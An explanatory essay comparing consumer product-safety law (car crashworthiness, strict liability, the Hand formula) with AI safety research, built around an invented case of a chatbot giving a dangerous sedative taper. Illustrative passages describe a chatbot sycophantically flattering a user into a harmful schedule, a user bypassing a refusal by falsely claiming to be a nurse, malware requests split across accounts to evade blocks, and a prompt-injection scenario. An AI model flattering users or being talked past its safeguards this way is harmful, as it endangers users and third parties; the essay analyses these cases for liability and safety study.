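# Consumer product safety and AI safety: why one tradition shaped the other so little

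## Two traditions that both use the word safety

Consumer product safety is the body of law and practice that governs the goods companies sell to the public. Courts, public agencies and manufacturers developed it during the twentieth century for cars, household appliances, medicines and toys. Its central question is whether a product is unreasonably dangerous to the people it reaches. AI safety is a much younger research field that developed separately, mostly out of the worry that advanced AI systems will escape human control or that people will use them to do harm on a very large scale.

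The two traditions have had little to do with each other, which is a bit odd, because AI systems are now mass-market goods. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. They ask chatbots about their taxes and medicines, and some of the answers are wrong.

### What product safety consists of

In the United States the tradition has four main parts: private lawsuits, public standards, incident reporting with recalls, and consumer-protection law against deceptive claims.

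The lawsuits fall under products liability, the law under which makers and sellers pay for injuries that defective products cause. A court decides whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the injury. Courts use several competing tests for what counts as a defect. Sometimes liability is strict, meaning that the injured person doesn't have to prove the maker was careless. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes a duty to make products safe for any reasonably foreseeable use, which can go beyond the use on the label. In one of its examples, a company sells software that finds abnormalities in MRI scans. The software is reliable only on sharp images, but the company never tells customers what resolution they need. If a doctor then misdiagnoses a patient from a low-resolution scan, the patient could sue for negligence and for failure to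 warn.

Much of the purpose of lawsuits is to prevent injuries, even though they are brought after one has happened. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) explains that the prospect of paying damages gives producers a reason to test their goods and add precautions, in theory up to the point where a further precaution would cost more than the harm it averts. Sharkey also stresses that litigation reveals information about risks. Regulators approve drugs based on trial data, and new risks almost always appear once a larger and more varied population takes them. The US Supreme Court has pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has limited resources to monitor the 11,000 drugs on the market, and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards.

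Public standards apply before anyone gets hurt, though the state steps in much earlier for some products than for others. A drug company has to submit clinical trial results to the FDA and wait for a review before it may sell a new drug, while a carmaker certifies its own cars against federal rules.

Those rules come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is responsible for vehicles and for equipment such as tires and car seats. It also crash-tests cars and, by its own account, reviews thousands of safety complaints each month. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, when an investigation finds a safety defect, the agency asks the manufacturer for a recall, and the manufacturer has to notify owners and then repair, replace or buy back the vehicle at no cost to them.

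The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates household goods. Congress created it in 1972 to "protect the public against unreasonable risks of injuries and deaths" from consumer products, and CPSC's *Who We Are* lists coffee makers, toys and lawn mowers among the products it covers. The agency can issue mandatory standards, ban a product that no standard would make safe enough, and obtain recalls. CPSC says it has a staff of about 520.

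The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. According to an FTC memo (2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The definition of unfairness seems broad enough to cover dangerous conduct as well as dishonesty. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed the two AI developers over possible consumer-protection violations.

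Congress set up the CPSC and the FTC as independent commissions, but they are now less independent of the president. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court let the president fire FTC commissioners at will, and that an appeals court then upheld the firing of three CPSC commissioners. The CPSC regained a quorum only in September 2026, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

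### What AI safety research studies

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe alignment as a leading approach to safety in both AI companies and academia. They argue that future AI agents with general intelligence and the wrong goals would pose catastrophic risks. They think aligned agents would also be dangerous, because people could use them for catastrophic ends. Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities, monitor how models behave, or examine a model's internal activity to try to work out what it is computing.

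On paper, AI safety is a broad field. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Malfunctions range from misleading medical advice to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. But the 2026 edition narrows its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition included.

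Two views about priorities have been very influential within that broad field. In the existential-risk framing, the central task of AI safety is to prevent human extinction or permanent loss of control. Experts disagree sharply about how likely these outcomes are. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider them implausible, while others think they are likely enough to merit attention given how bad they would be.

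On the security framing, the central task is to stop AI from aiding or carrying out attacks, above all cyber, biological and chemical ones. Britain adopted this view openly in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The UK government (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and gave as examples chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A press release from the UK government added that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. (Engineers also use "security" for the protection of the AI system itself, for instance against theft of its code. That is a different thing.)

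People who hold either view can agree that a chatbot may hurt the person using it, but they rank the harm a bad answer does to an ordinary user well below their other concerns.

### Kinds of harm

User harm is injury to a person from their own use of an AI product. Third-party harm is injury to someone who neither bought nor used it. The standard example of a third party is a pedestrian, and American product law has covered pedestrians for about a century. Sharkey describes how *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a car, made it possible for drivers and injured bystanders to sue a manufacturer they had no contract with.

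Catastrophic harm is defined by its scale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses the term "severe harm" for incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Most victims of such an incident would presumably be third parties.

Harm also differs from hazard. In the glossary that Bengio and colleagues give, a hazard is any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A frayed cord on a plugged-in kettle is a hazard, and the harm occurs when someone gets a shock. Product-safety agencies learn about many hazards by collecting injury reports and tracing the injuries back to the product. People who worry about AI catastrophe cannot work this way because, as Shah and colleagues say, nobody can wait for severe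 harms to occur before deciding how to prevent them.

### A wrong answer about a medicine

Suppose a woman has taken a sedative every night for six years. Stopping this kind of drug quickly can cause seizures, and her doctor has told her to come off it slowly. She asks a general-purpose chatbot for a week-by-week plan, and it gives her a schedule that takes her down to nothing in ten days, when a safe one would have taken months. On the ninth day she has a seizure.

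The woman is invented, but AI models do give bad medical answers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are generally more reliable, so the figure shouldn't be read as a current error rate.

The schedule was a hazard from the moment it appeared on her screen. If she had shown it to a pharmacist who rejected it, it would still have been a hazard, but it would have caused no harm. Her seizure is user harm. If she had been driving and her car had hit a cyclist, the cyclist's injuries would be third-party harm. None of this is catastrophic, at least unless the same error reached an enormous number of patients at once.

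A products lawyer would start with the woman's seizure and work back to what the company did. The lawyer would ask whether the company could have foreseen that people would ask its chatbot how to come off a medicine, which it almost certainly could. The next questions would be whether the company could have designed the chatbot differently, perhaps to check drug and dose against a medical reference or send such questions to a pharmacist, whether it warned her somewhere she would look, and whether the schedule caused the seizure. The company would no doubt answer that she had ignored her doctor. The Brookings brief accepts that some users have only themselves to blame, like a driver who crashes at twice the speed limit, but typing a question into a product that exists to answer questions is less reckless than that. The lawyer would also want the company's records of earlier complaints and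 its own tests, and would have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a "product" at all.

A recall regulator would care less about this patient than about the next ones. It would ask how many other people received a ten-day schedule, which versions of the model produce it, and in response to what wording. It would also ask whether the company can correct the fault and reach the people who already have a bad schedule.

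These are good questions, but no American official clearly has the job of asking them. The FDA, not the CPSC, regulates drugs, and in any case nothing was wrong with the tablets. The FDA also reviews medical devices, but a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot would surely dispute that the chatbot is one. The seizure would not belong in the CPSC's injury database either, which draws on reports from hospital emergency departments. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), the database's guidelines instruct hospitals not to report visits associated with medicines or medical devices. The office was protesting because the commission had begun asking hospitals for far broader records than those guidelines call for. The FTC could ask whether the company had oversold the chatbot's medical knowledge, but that is a narrower question than whether the chatbot is safe.

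An alignment researcher would want to know what was going on inside the model. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias instilled by training. If the system did not know that its output would lead to harm, they call the case a mistake. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A chatbot that simply has the pharmacology wrong has also made a mistake in this sense. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should deal with them. One seizure also falls far below their bar for severe harm. They say that other risks are important, but a researcher working from their plan would find nothing here to study.

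In a variation of this case, the chatbot first proposes a four-month schedule. The woman replies that she can't bear another month on the drug, and the chatbot gives her the ten-day version and compliments her determination. She has the same seizure, but the chatbot's behavior now looks like sycophancy, which alignment researchers do study. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's good.

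A security evaluator would ask whether the model could help an attacker, and this story has no attacker. Evaluators also often test a model by setting it dangerous tasks and scoring how well it does them. If it scores badly, the developer can argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to do the damage, which Shah and colleagues call an "inability" safety case. A chatbot that is bad at pharmacology would tend to look reassuring on such a test, even though being bad at pharmacology is what put the woman on her kitchen floor. The evaluator would be concerned only if someone had planted the ten-day schedule on a web page, with hidden instructions that made the chatbot repeat it, because that would be a prompt injection attack.

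So a lawyer could spend years on a seizure that a safety researcher would have no reason to investigate. How do the two traditions differ, apart from the size of the harms they deal with? Why did harms to ordinary users get so little research attention when there are hundreds of millions of them? What would product-safety reasoning add to the study of AI if the people who build and test these systems used it?

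## How car safety moved from blaming drivers to changing designs

For the first half of the twentieth century, most Americans who tried to reduce road deaths focused on improving drivers. They taught driving in schools, ran safety campaigns and fined people for speeding. This was reasonable, since many crashes begin with a driver's mistake. But how badly people are hurt also depends on the car, so a designer can sometimes prevent an injury without preventing the mistake that led to it. For example, two drivers can drift across the center line at the same speed, and one can escape serious injury because his car was better designed.

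### The second collision

When a car hits something, it stops, but the people inside keep moving until they hit the car. Safety researchers called this the second collision. In a car of the early 1960s, an unbelted driver would hit a rigid steering column, a metal instrument panel and protruding knobs. A car's crashworthiness is how well it protects its occupants in the second collision.

Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer, brought the idea to a wide public in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). Its best-known chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension, Nader argued, could make drivers lose control in a turn. More broadly, he charged that carmakers knew how to make crashes less deadly but preferred to spend the money on styling, and that a "traffic safety establishment" close to the industry kept the public's attention on bad driving. He summed up its attitude as "damn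 the driver and spare the car". Federal engineers tested the Corvair in 1972 and found it no more likely to go out of control than comparable cars of its day. This weakened Nader's case against the suspension, but the argument about the second collision didn't depend on it.

The National Safety Council counted 49,000 deaths in motor vehicle accidents in 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate the car safety critic Ralph Nader's life, and in March 1966 the company's president had to apologize to him before a Senate subcommittee. The publicity helped the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act pass Congress that year. Under the Act, the federal government set minimum safety standards for new cars, and the first standards took effect in January 1968. Congress wanted to protect people both from accidents caused by a car's design and from injury when accidents happened.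 The Act also started federal vehicle recalls.

William Haddon, a physician who studied road injuries much as an epidemiologist studies disease, became the first head of the agency that wrote the standards. He thought that an injury happens when a body absorbs more energy than it can take, and that people could intervene at many points to prevent this. He arranged those points in a grid, now known as the Haddon matrix, with the phases of a crash down the side and the person, the vehicle and the surroundings across the top.

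For example, on February 18, 1964, Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in Michigan while driving a borrowed 1963 Corvair. The impact on the left front corner drove the steering mechanism back into his head. The Eighth Circuit's opinion in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968) records his complaint that the solid steering shaft started 2.7 inches ahead of the front tires, so it took the first force of the crash and carried it toward him like a spear. The judges didn't say what caused the collision, so most of the entries below are things that could help in a crash of this kind, not facts about this one.

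| | Driver | Car | Road and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Sober, rested and on the right side of the road | Brakes and tires good enough to avoid the collision | A barrier between opposing lanes; ice cleared |
| During the crash | Seat belt fastened | A steering column that collapses instead of moving toward the driver | No trees or poles beside the road for the car to hit next |
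| After the crash | Fit enough to survive the injury | A fuel tank that doesn't leak; doors that open | A fast ambulance and a hospital that can treat head injuries |

A campaign against bad driving deals almost entirely with the top left cell, the driver before a crash. Larsen's lawsuit was about the middle cell, the car during a crash, because he claimed that the Corvair's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash.

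### A duty to design for the crash

General Motors replied that it had no duty to make a car that was safe to crash in, because a car is meant for transportation and nobody intends to collide. Another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, had accepted the same argument in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a suit over a death in a car whose frame had no side rails. The trial judge in Larsen's case followed *Evans* and dismissed the suit.

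The Eighth Circuit reversed. Its judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. They reasoned that a company that knows this can't treat collisions as outside the use of its product merely because it doesn't want them to happen. The judges held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care in design to avoid exposing users to an unreasonable risk of injury in a collision.

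The court limited this duty. Carmakers don't have to build an accident-proof car, "or even one that floats on water", and they pay only for the harm that the bad design added. If Larsen would have broken his arm in any car, General Motors doesn't owe him for the arm. The company objected that juries would struggle to work out how much harm the design had added, but the judges answered that juries already divide up damages in other kinds of cases. The judges based the duty on negligence and left strict liability to the states. They also rejected the company's argument that safety standards should come only from the new federal agency, because under the 1966 Act a carmaker could meet every federal standard and still be liable.

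Other courts were slow to accept *Larsen*. In 1972 a federal judge predicted that Maryland would follow it, but a Maryland appeals court then rejected it (Haase, *Automobile Crashworthiness*). Hoenig and Werber, in *Automobile "Crashworthiness"*, called the theory "an untenable doctrine" and suspected plaintiffs' lawyers of wanting a new source of fees. But carmakers have faced crashworthiness suits since the early 1970s, according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994).

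The most notorious case concerned the Ford Pinto. Wu (2015), in *Product Liability Issues in the U.S. and Associated Risk Management*, describes how a Pinto stalled on a highway and another car hit it from behind at 28 miles per hour. The fuel tank ruptured, the driver burned to death, and her 13-year-old passenger survived with severe injuries. Ford hadn't caused the collision, but the jury heard that an $11 part could have prevented the fire. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which a court later cut to $3.5 million.

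### How many lives safer cars saved

The fatality rate per mile on American roads fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010 and has not improved since, according to Maheshri and Winston (2026) in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. Because the rate had been falling for more than four decades before Congress passed the 1966 Act, the trend alone is weak evidence of the Act's effect.

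The best-known estimate of what vehicle design contributed to safety is Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. Kahane, who is retired from NHTSA, started from records of actual deaths and estimated how many more people would have died without each technology. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in frontal crashes with other vehicles, in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. NHTSA's crash studies found that air bags cut the risk of death for such drivers by 25.3%, so without air bags about 510 would have died. Belts cut the risk by 42%, so without belts either, 879 would have died. The steering columns cut it by 12.1%, so if the cars had also had rigid columns, 1,000 would have died. In this example, the three technologies together saved 619 people.

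Kahane did the same for about twenty technologies and estimated that they saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. The yearly figure rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012. Energy-absorbing steering assemblies, which reduce injuries like Larsen's, account for about 80,000 of the lives saved.

Seat belts account for more than half of the total, however, and they work only when people fasten them. The number of lives saved rose most steeply, from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, as states began to fine people who didn't wear them. The improvement therefore came partly from engineers' changes to cars and partly from legislators' return to changing how drivers behaved.

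Safer vehicles also explain only part of the decline. Safety+Health's *NHTSA: Safer vehicles have saved 600K lives* reports that the occupant fatality rate fell 81% from 1960 to 2012, and lists safer roads among the other causes. Kahane estimates that vehicle improvements alone would have cut the risk by 56%.

Kahane calls part of the method "a leap of faith", because nobody can identify the people a belt saved. The estimate also assumes that people would have driven the same way without any safety equipment.

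### Peltzman's objection

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman disputed the assumption that people would drive the same way in safer cars. He argued that drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely, so if crashes become less dangerous, some will drive faster. This would reduce the benefit of the safety equipment and could eliminate it. Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the new rules, compared it with the actual rate, and found no net reduction in deaths. The gains to people in cars were offset by more deaths among pedestrians and others outside them, so on this account regulation had moved some of the danger from users to third parties.

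Economists sometimes illustrate the point by imagining a spike on every steering wheel, aimed at the driver's chest. People would presumably drive very carefully. Larsen said, in effect, that his Corvair had such a spike, but a driver who doesn't know about it has no reason to slow down. By the same logic, drivers should respond less to protection they never notice, such as a collapsing steering column, than to a belt they put on every morning.

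Critics soon challenged Peltzman's numbers. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that Peltzman had mishandled motorcycle deaths and used some poor proxy measures. After correcting for both, Robertson found a drop in deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found riskier driving, but not nearly enough to cancel the engineering gains. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

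Seat-belt laws offer a cleaner test of whether protected drivers take more risks, because states passed them in different years. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than NHTSA assumed, and found no significant evidence of riskier driving. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, added 22 years of data and found that laws letting police stop a car for a belt violation alone were associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths. If belted drivers took more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. Most of the analyses showed no such increase, but a few did, mainly when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight.

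The strongest modern support for Peltzman is weaker than it looks. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. It concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips, but it never observed anyone's speed. Its sample also contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so it could easily have missed a real reduction in serious injuries.

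Maheshri and Winston have since made a more general criticism. Studies based on crash tests and police reports estimate that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole populations put the reduction at about 10%. They attribute the gap to crash data, which leave out the crashes that didn't happen and can't show whether people drive differently when belted. If they are right, figures like Kahane's are too high. But part of the gap probably comes from what the studies measure. Several of the low figures come from studies of belt laws, which change the habits of only some people. If nobody wore a belt until a law persuaded a quarter of them to, and belts halved the risk of death for those people, total deaths would fall by about 12%.

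Peltzman no longer defends the original study. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he stands by the theory but calls the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would tell an undergraduate to redo. That seems about right, since people surely do respond to safer products. The true number of lives saved may be well below 613,501, but little support remains for the claim that people's response cancels the benefit.

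### Who should pay for misuse

A court that expects manufacturers to plan for crashes also has to decide whether they should plan for foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the maker didn't intend but could have predicted. Manufacturers must design for such misuse or warn about it, but courts haven't always required this. In 1962 a Texas court declined to hold General Motors liable for an ignition switch that let drivers remove the key with the engine running. Leaving a running car unattended was illegal, and the court wouldn't presume that the company should have expected people to break the law.

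In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), the Fourth Circuit said that the test under *Larsen* is whether a car's design creates an unreasonable risk. Foreseeability alone can't be the test, because almost every kind of crash is foreseeable. The judges observed that drivers had by then "discovered just about every conceivable way of wrecking an automobile". If foreseeability were enough, every car would have to be crash-proof.

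John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wants to go much further than either court. His post on the forum LessWrong, *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, answers a commenter who had said that making cars "robust to misuse" isn't the manufacturer's job. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a product is widely available, some people will use it carelessly and some will misuse it on purpose. With enough users this is practically certain.
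2. Telling users to be careful, or making them pay for their mistakes, won't stop this. Care is cheap on any one occasion, but people won't take it on every occasion. Only a change in the design can prevent the harm across the whole population.
3. Liability should usually fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. By the second premise, that is the designer.
4. Liability isn't a ban. If the product does more good than harm, the maker can pay for the harm, raise the price and go on selling.

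So makers should usually be liable, for deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Wentworth's example for the first two premises is a bomber that had identical levers for the flaps and landing gear side by side. Pilots kept retracting the gear as they landed, until someone put a small rubber wheel on one of the levers. He also points to workers' compensation, under which American employers pay a fixed amount for almost any injury on the job, whoever was at fault. Employers kept hiring but installed guards on machines, and accident rates fell.

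The history of seat belts counts against the second premise as Wentworth states it. He sees "~zero chance" that users in aggregate will avoid misuse, even if misuse costs them. Yet Maheshri and Winston report that belt use rose from 19% in 1985 to about 68% in 1995, as nearly every state passed a belt law. Millions of people began wearing belts, partly because they faced a fine. A weaker premise survives: *some* users will always err, and a designer can often protect them more cheaply than anyone can change their behavior.

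AI companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and some users deliberately look for ways around the refusals. Suppose the woman who wanted to stop her sedative gets a refusal and a suggestion to call a pharmacist. She then types that she is a nurse asking for a patient, and the chatbot gives her the ten-day schedule. Wentworth's argument applies well to her case, even though she lied to get past a safeguard. Plenty of people will tell that lie, and the company can predict it as easily as a carmaker can predict speeding. The chatbot needs to give a safe schedule whether or not the company can detect the lie, because a ten-day schedule is just as dangerous for a nurse's patient.

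Suppose a man spends three weeks getting a chatbot to help him write malicious software, splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts, and then empties a stranger's savings. The first premise still holds, since someone was bound to try. But the rubber wheel worked because no pilot was trying to get around it, and this man changes his approach every time the company blocks him. One commenter on the post objects on these grounds that Wentworth conflates negligence with malice. Constant care is a burden on honest users, so it makes sense to relieve them of it with one design change. A thief can refrain from stealing without any effort, while stopping him by design is very hard.

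Wentworth replies that the maker should pay the victim and then sue the culprit. The maker would then bear the loss when the culprit can't cover the damage, as with a gunman on a shooting spree. Wentworth thinks the seller of such a dangerous product should have to insure the public against its customers. This would help the stranger, who is unlikely to get her savings back from the thief, but it is a better argument for compensation than for prevention. Another commenter asks whether Boeing should have paid for the September 11 attacks, and points out that more expensive air travel would have reduced flights without reducing the number of terrorists. The fourth premise is also weaker here, because one enormous claim could bankrupt a company whose product does far more good than harm, and a company that gives its chatbot away has no price to raise.

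*Larsen* suggests a narrower question for both cases, which is whether the company took reasonable care given what designers knew how to do at the time. A safeguard that a user can bypass with one false sentence looks a lot like the Corvair's steering shaft, but one that took a determined expert three weeks to bypass probably doesn't.

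## When a product is legally defective, and whether a chatbot is a product

The duty in *Larsen* rested on negligence, so Erling Larsen still had to prove that General Motors had been careless. Some American courts had already stopped requiring that. Under strict liability, he would have had to prove only that the car was defective and that the defect injured him. Such a claim depends heavily on the meaning of "defective", which courts worked out in cases about wheels, bottles and power tools. Lawyers are now trying to apply those rulings to chatbots, and the companies reply that a chatbot isn't a product.

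### From careless makers to defective products

At the start of the twentieth century, someone hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only the business that had sold it to them. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer, and the weak wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled while he was in the car. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and could have found the fault by inspecting it. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it can expect to use its product, even if they have no contract with it. But MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless.

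A manufacturer's carelessness can be very hard to prove. Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. She had no way of knowing what had gone wrong at the bottling plant. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the state's supreme court upheld her verdict, ruling that the jury could infer carelessness from the explosion itself. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the court should openly hold the bottler liable whether or not it had been careless. He argued that a bottler can anticipate some hazards and guard against them, while the public can't. He also argued that an injury may ruin the person who suffers it, but the maker can insure against it and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product.

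The court adopted Traynor's view nineteen years later. William Greenman was using a combination power tool, a gift from his wife, to turn a piece of wood when it flew out and struck his forehead. His witnesses blamed weak screws. The manufacturer objected that he had not notified it as promptly as warranty law required. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), Traynor wrote for the court that warranty law didn't matter, because a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when a defect in its product injures someone.

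The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, then wrote the rule into section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). Restatements summarize court-made law. They aren't binding, but courts often follow them, and most states adopted some version of this one. Under section 402A, the seller of a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" must pay for the physical harm it does to a user, even if the seller took all possible care. In its comments, the institute explains that whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is unreasonably dangerous, but good whiskey isn't unreasonably dangerous just because it makes some people drunk, since everybody knows that it does. The institute took no position on injured bystanders, but the California court extended strict liability to them in 1969.

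The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) divides defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, like a flaw in one bottle. The maker is liable however careful it was.
- A design defect is a danger present in every unit because of how the maker designed the product, like the rigid steering shaft that Larsen complained of.
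- A failure to warn is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. The company that never told doctors what resolution its MRI software needed would be an example.

Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. To decide whether a design or warning was good enough, a court has to ask what the maker could reasonably have done instead, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

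### How courts judge a design

Courts mainly use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, which comes from section 402A, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The Third Restatement favors a demanding version of risk-utility, in which the injured person has to identify a reasonable alternative design. The maker must have been able to adopt that alternative at acceptable cost, and it must have reduced the foreseeable risk and been safer overall. A collapsing steering column that would have saved Larsen's head but made the car much harder to steer wouldn't qualify.

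California is more generous to plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can use either test, and once they show the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That could matter a good deal for chatbots, because the largest group of lawsuits over ChatGPT is in California.

The consumer-expectations test looks easier for plaintiffs because it needs no engineering evidence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who are suing over the death of their 16-year-old son, rely on this test. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode at a stoplight, but not how its front wheel assembly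 should behave when another car hits it at an angle.

A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself seems like the car that explodes at a stoplight. Jurors wouldn't need an expert to tell them that people expect better. The schedule for stopping a sedative is a harder case. Most users know that chatbots make mistakes, but many would still be surprised to get a schedule that causes a seizure. There's probably no settled answer to how often an ordinary consumer expects a chatbot to be wrong about a drug, partly because the products have changed so fast, so the plaintiff's lawyer would likely argue about risk and utility instead.

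### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of that kind of reasoning in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a negligence case. A barge had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the judges had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand wrote that it depended on three things: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner has a duty to take the precaution if

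B < P × L.

Suppose a company could make its chatbot check every schedule for stopping a medicine against a clinical reference. Users ask for such schedules two million times a year. The check would cost $3 million a year, including engineers, a license for the reference and an allowance for users who get slower or less helpful answers, so B is $1.50 per conversation. L, the average cost of a serious injury, is $500,000. P should be the probability, per conversation, of an injury that the check would prevent, because adding the check wouldn't avoid the cost of other injuries.

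| P | Injuries prevented per year | P × L | Is the $1.50 check due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | $5.00 | Yes |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 6 | $1.50 | Break-even |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | $0.50 | No |

These numbers are invented. A real company could estimate B fairly well and L roughly, but P is harder to estimate because an injury happens only if the chatbot gives a dangerous schedule, the user follows it, and the user's body reacts badly. If the chances are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10, P is 1 in 100,000 and the company should add the check. If only 1 user in 100 follows the schedule, P is 1 in a million and the company doesn't need to.

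Testing the chatbot helps with only the first of the three chances, and it takes many trials. If testers run 1,000 conversations and see no dangerous schedule, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. With the other two chances still at 1 in 10, P could be as high as 3 in 100,000, ten times the break-even value. Testers would need about 10,000 conversations without a dangerous schedule to bring that upper limit down to break-even. A chatbot company can run that many overnight, but someone has to check the schedules, and finding out how many real users follow the chatbot's advice would take longer.

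A company can't escape liability just by never looking into P, since courts ask what a reasonable maker would have known. But the injured person still has to persuade a jury that P was high enough, and most of the relevant evidence is in the company's records. Lawsuits can bring that evidence to light, which is one of the better arguments for allowing them to go ahead. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) argues that this information is especially valuable while regulators don't yet know what to require. One of Sharkey's examples is fracking, which uses high-pressure fluid to crack rock and release oil and gas. At first, nobody knew its risks well enough to write good rules. Sharkey also quotes the head of the FDA, who said that language models have "got to be regulated" but that even the leading companies had few good ideas about how.

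The obvious weakness is that somebody has to get hurt first. Companies also often settle, and a settlement can keep the evidence private.

### Why AI strains the tests

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time because it normally picks its words partly at random. If the dangerous schedule appears once in a thousand tries, that answer could be seen as either a manufacturing defect or a design defect. It resembles a manufacturing defect because, as with Escola's bottle, most units were fine and one failed. But every user talks to the same model, and it was exactly as the company had built it when it gave the bad answer, which suggests a design defect.

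Under the Third Restatement, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, so a court needs to know what the maker intended. This is simple for an air bag, because engineers specify the conditions in which it should inflate. If it follows the specification in a crash and the passenger gets hurt anyway, it hasn't malfunctioned, and the passenger would have to argue that the specification itself was a bad design. Developers of AI safeguards don't usually have such a specification. They set a goal that just describes the safe outcome, such as "don't crash" or "filter harmful content".

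So every harm that the safeguard was supposed to prevent is arguably a departure from what the developer intended. If a court took this literally, the developer would be strictly liable for every failure of its filter, even if the filter was the best anyone could build. A developer with no filter would not be liable on this theory, because its product would not have departed from any promised safeguard. That would be a bad rule, because it would punish companies for trying to make their products safer.

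A court might not go that far. General Motors presumably intended that nobody would get hurt in a Corvair, but courts don't treat a hope like that as part of a car's design. AI is somewhat different because developers often train a model by scoring its answers against their goal for it. The goal is then part of how they build the product, and it may be the closest thing they have to a blueprint.

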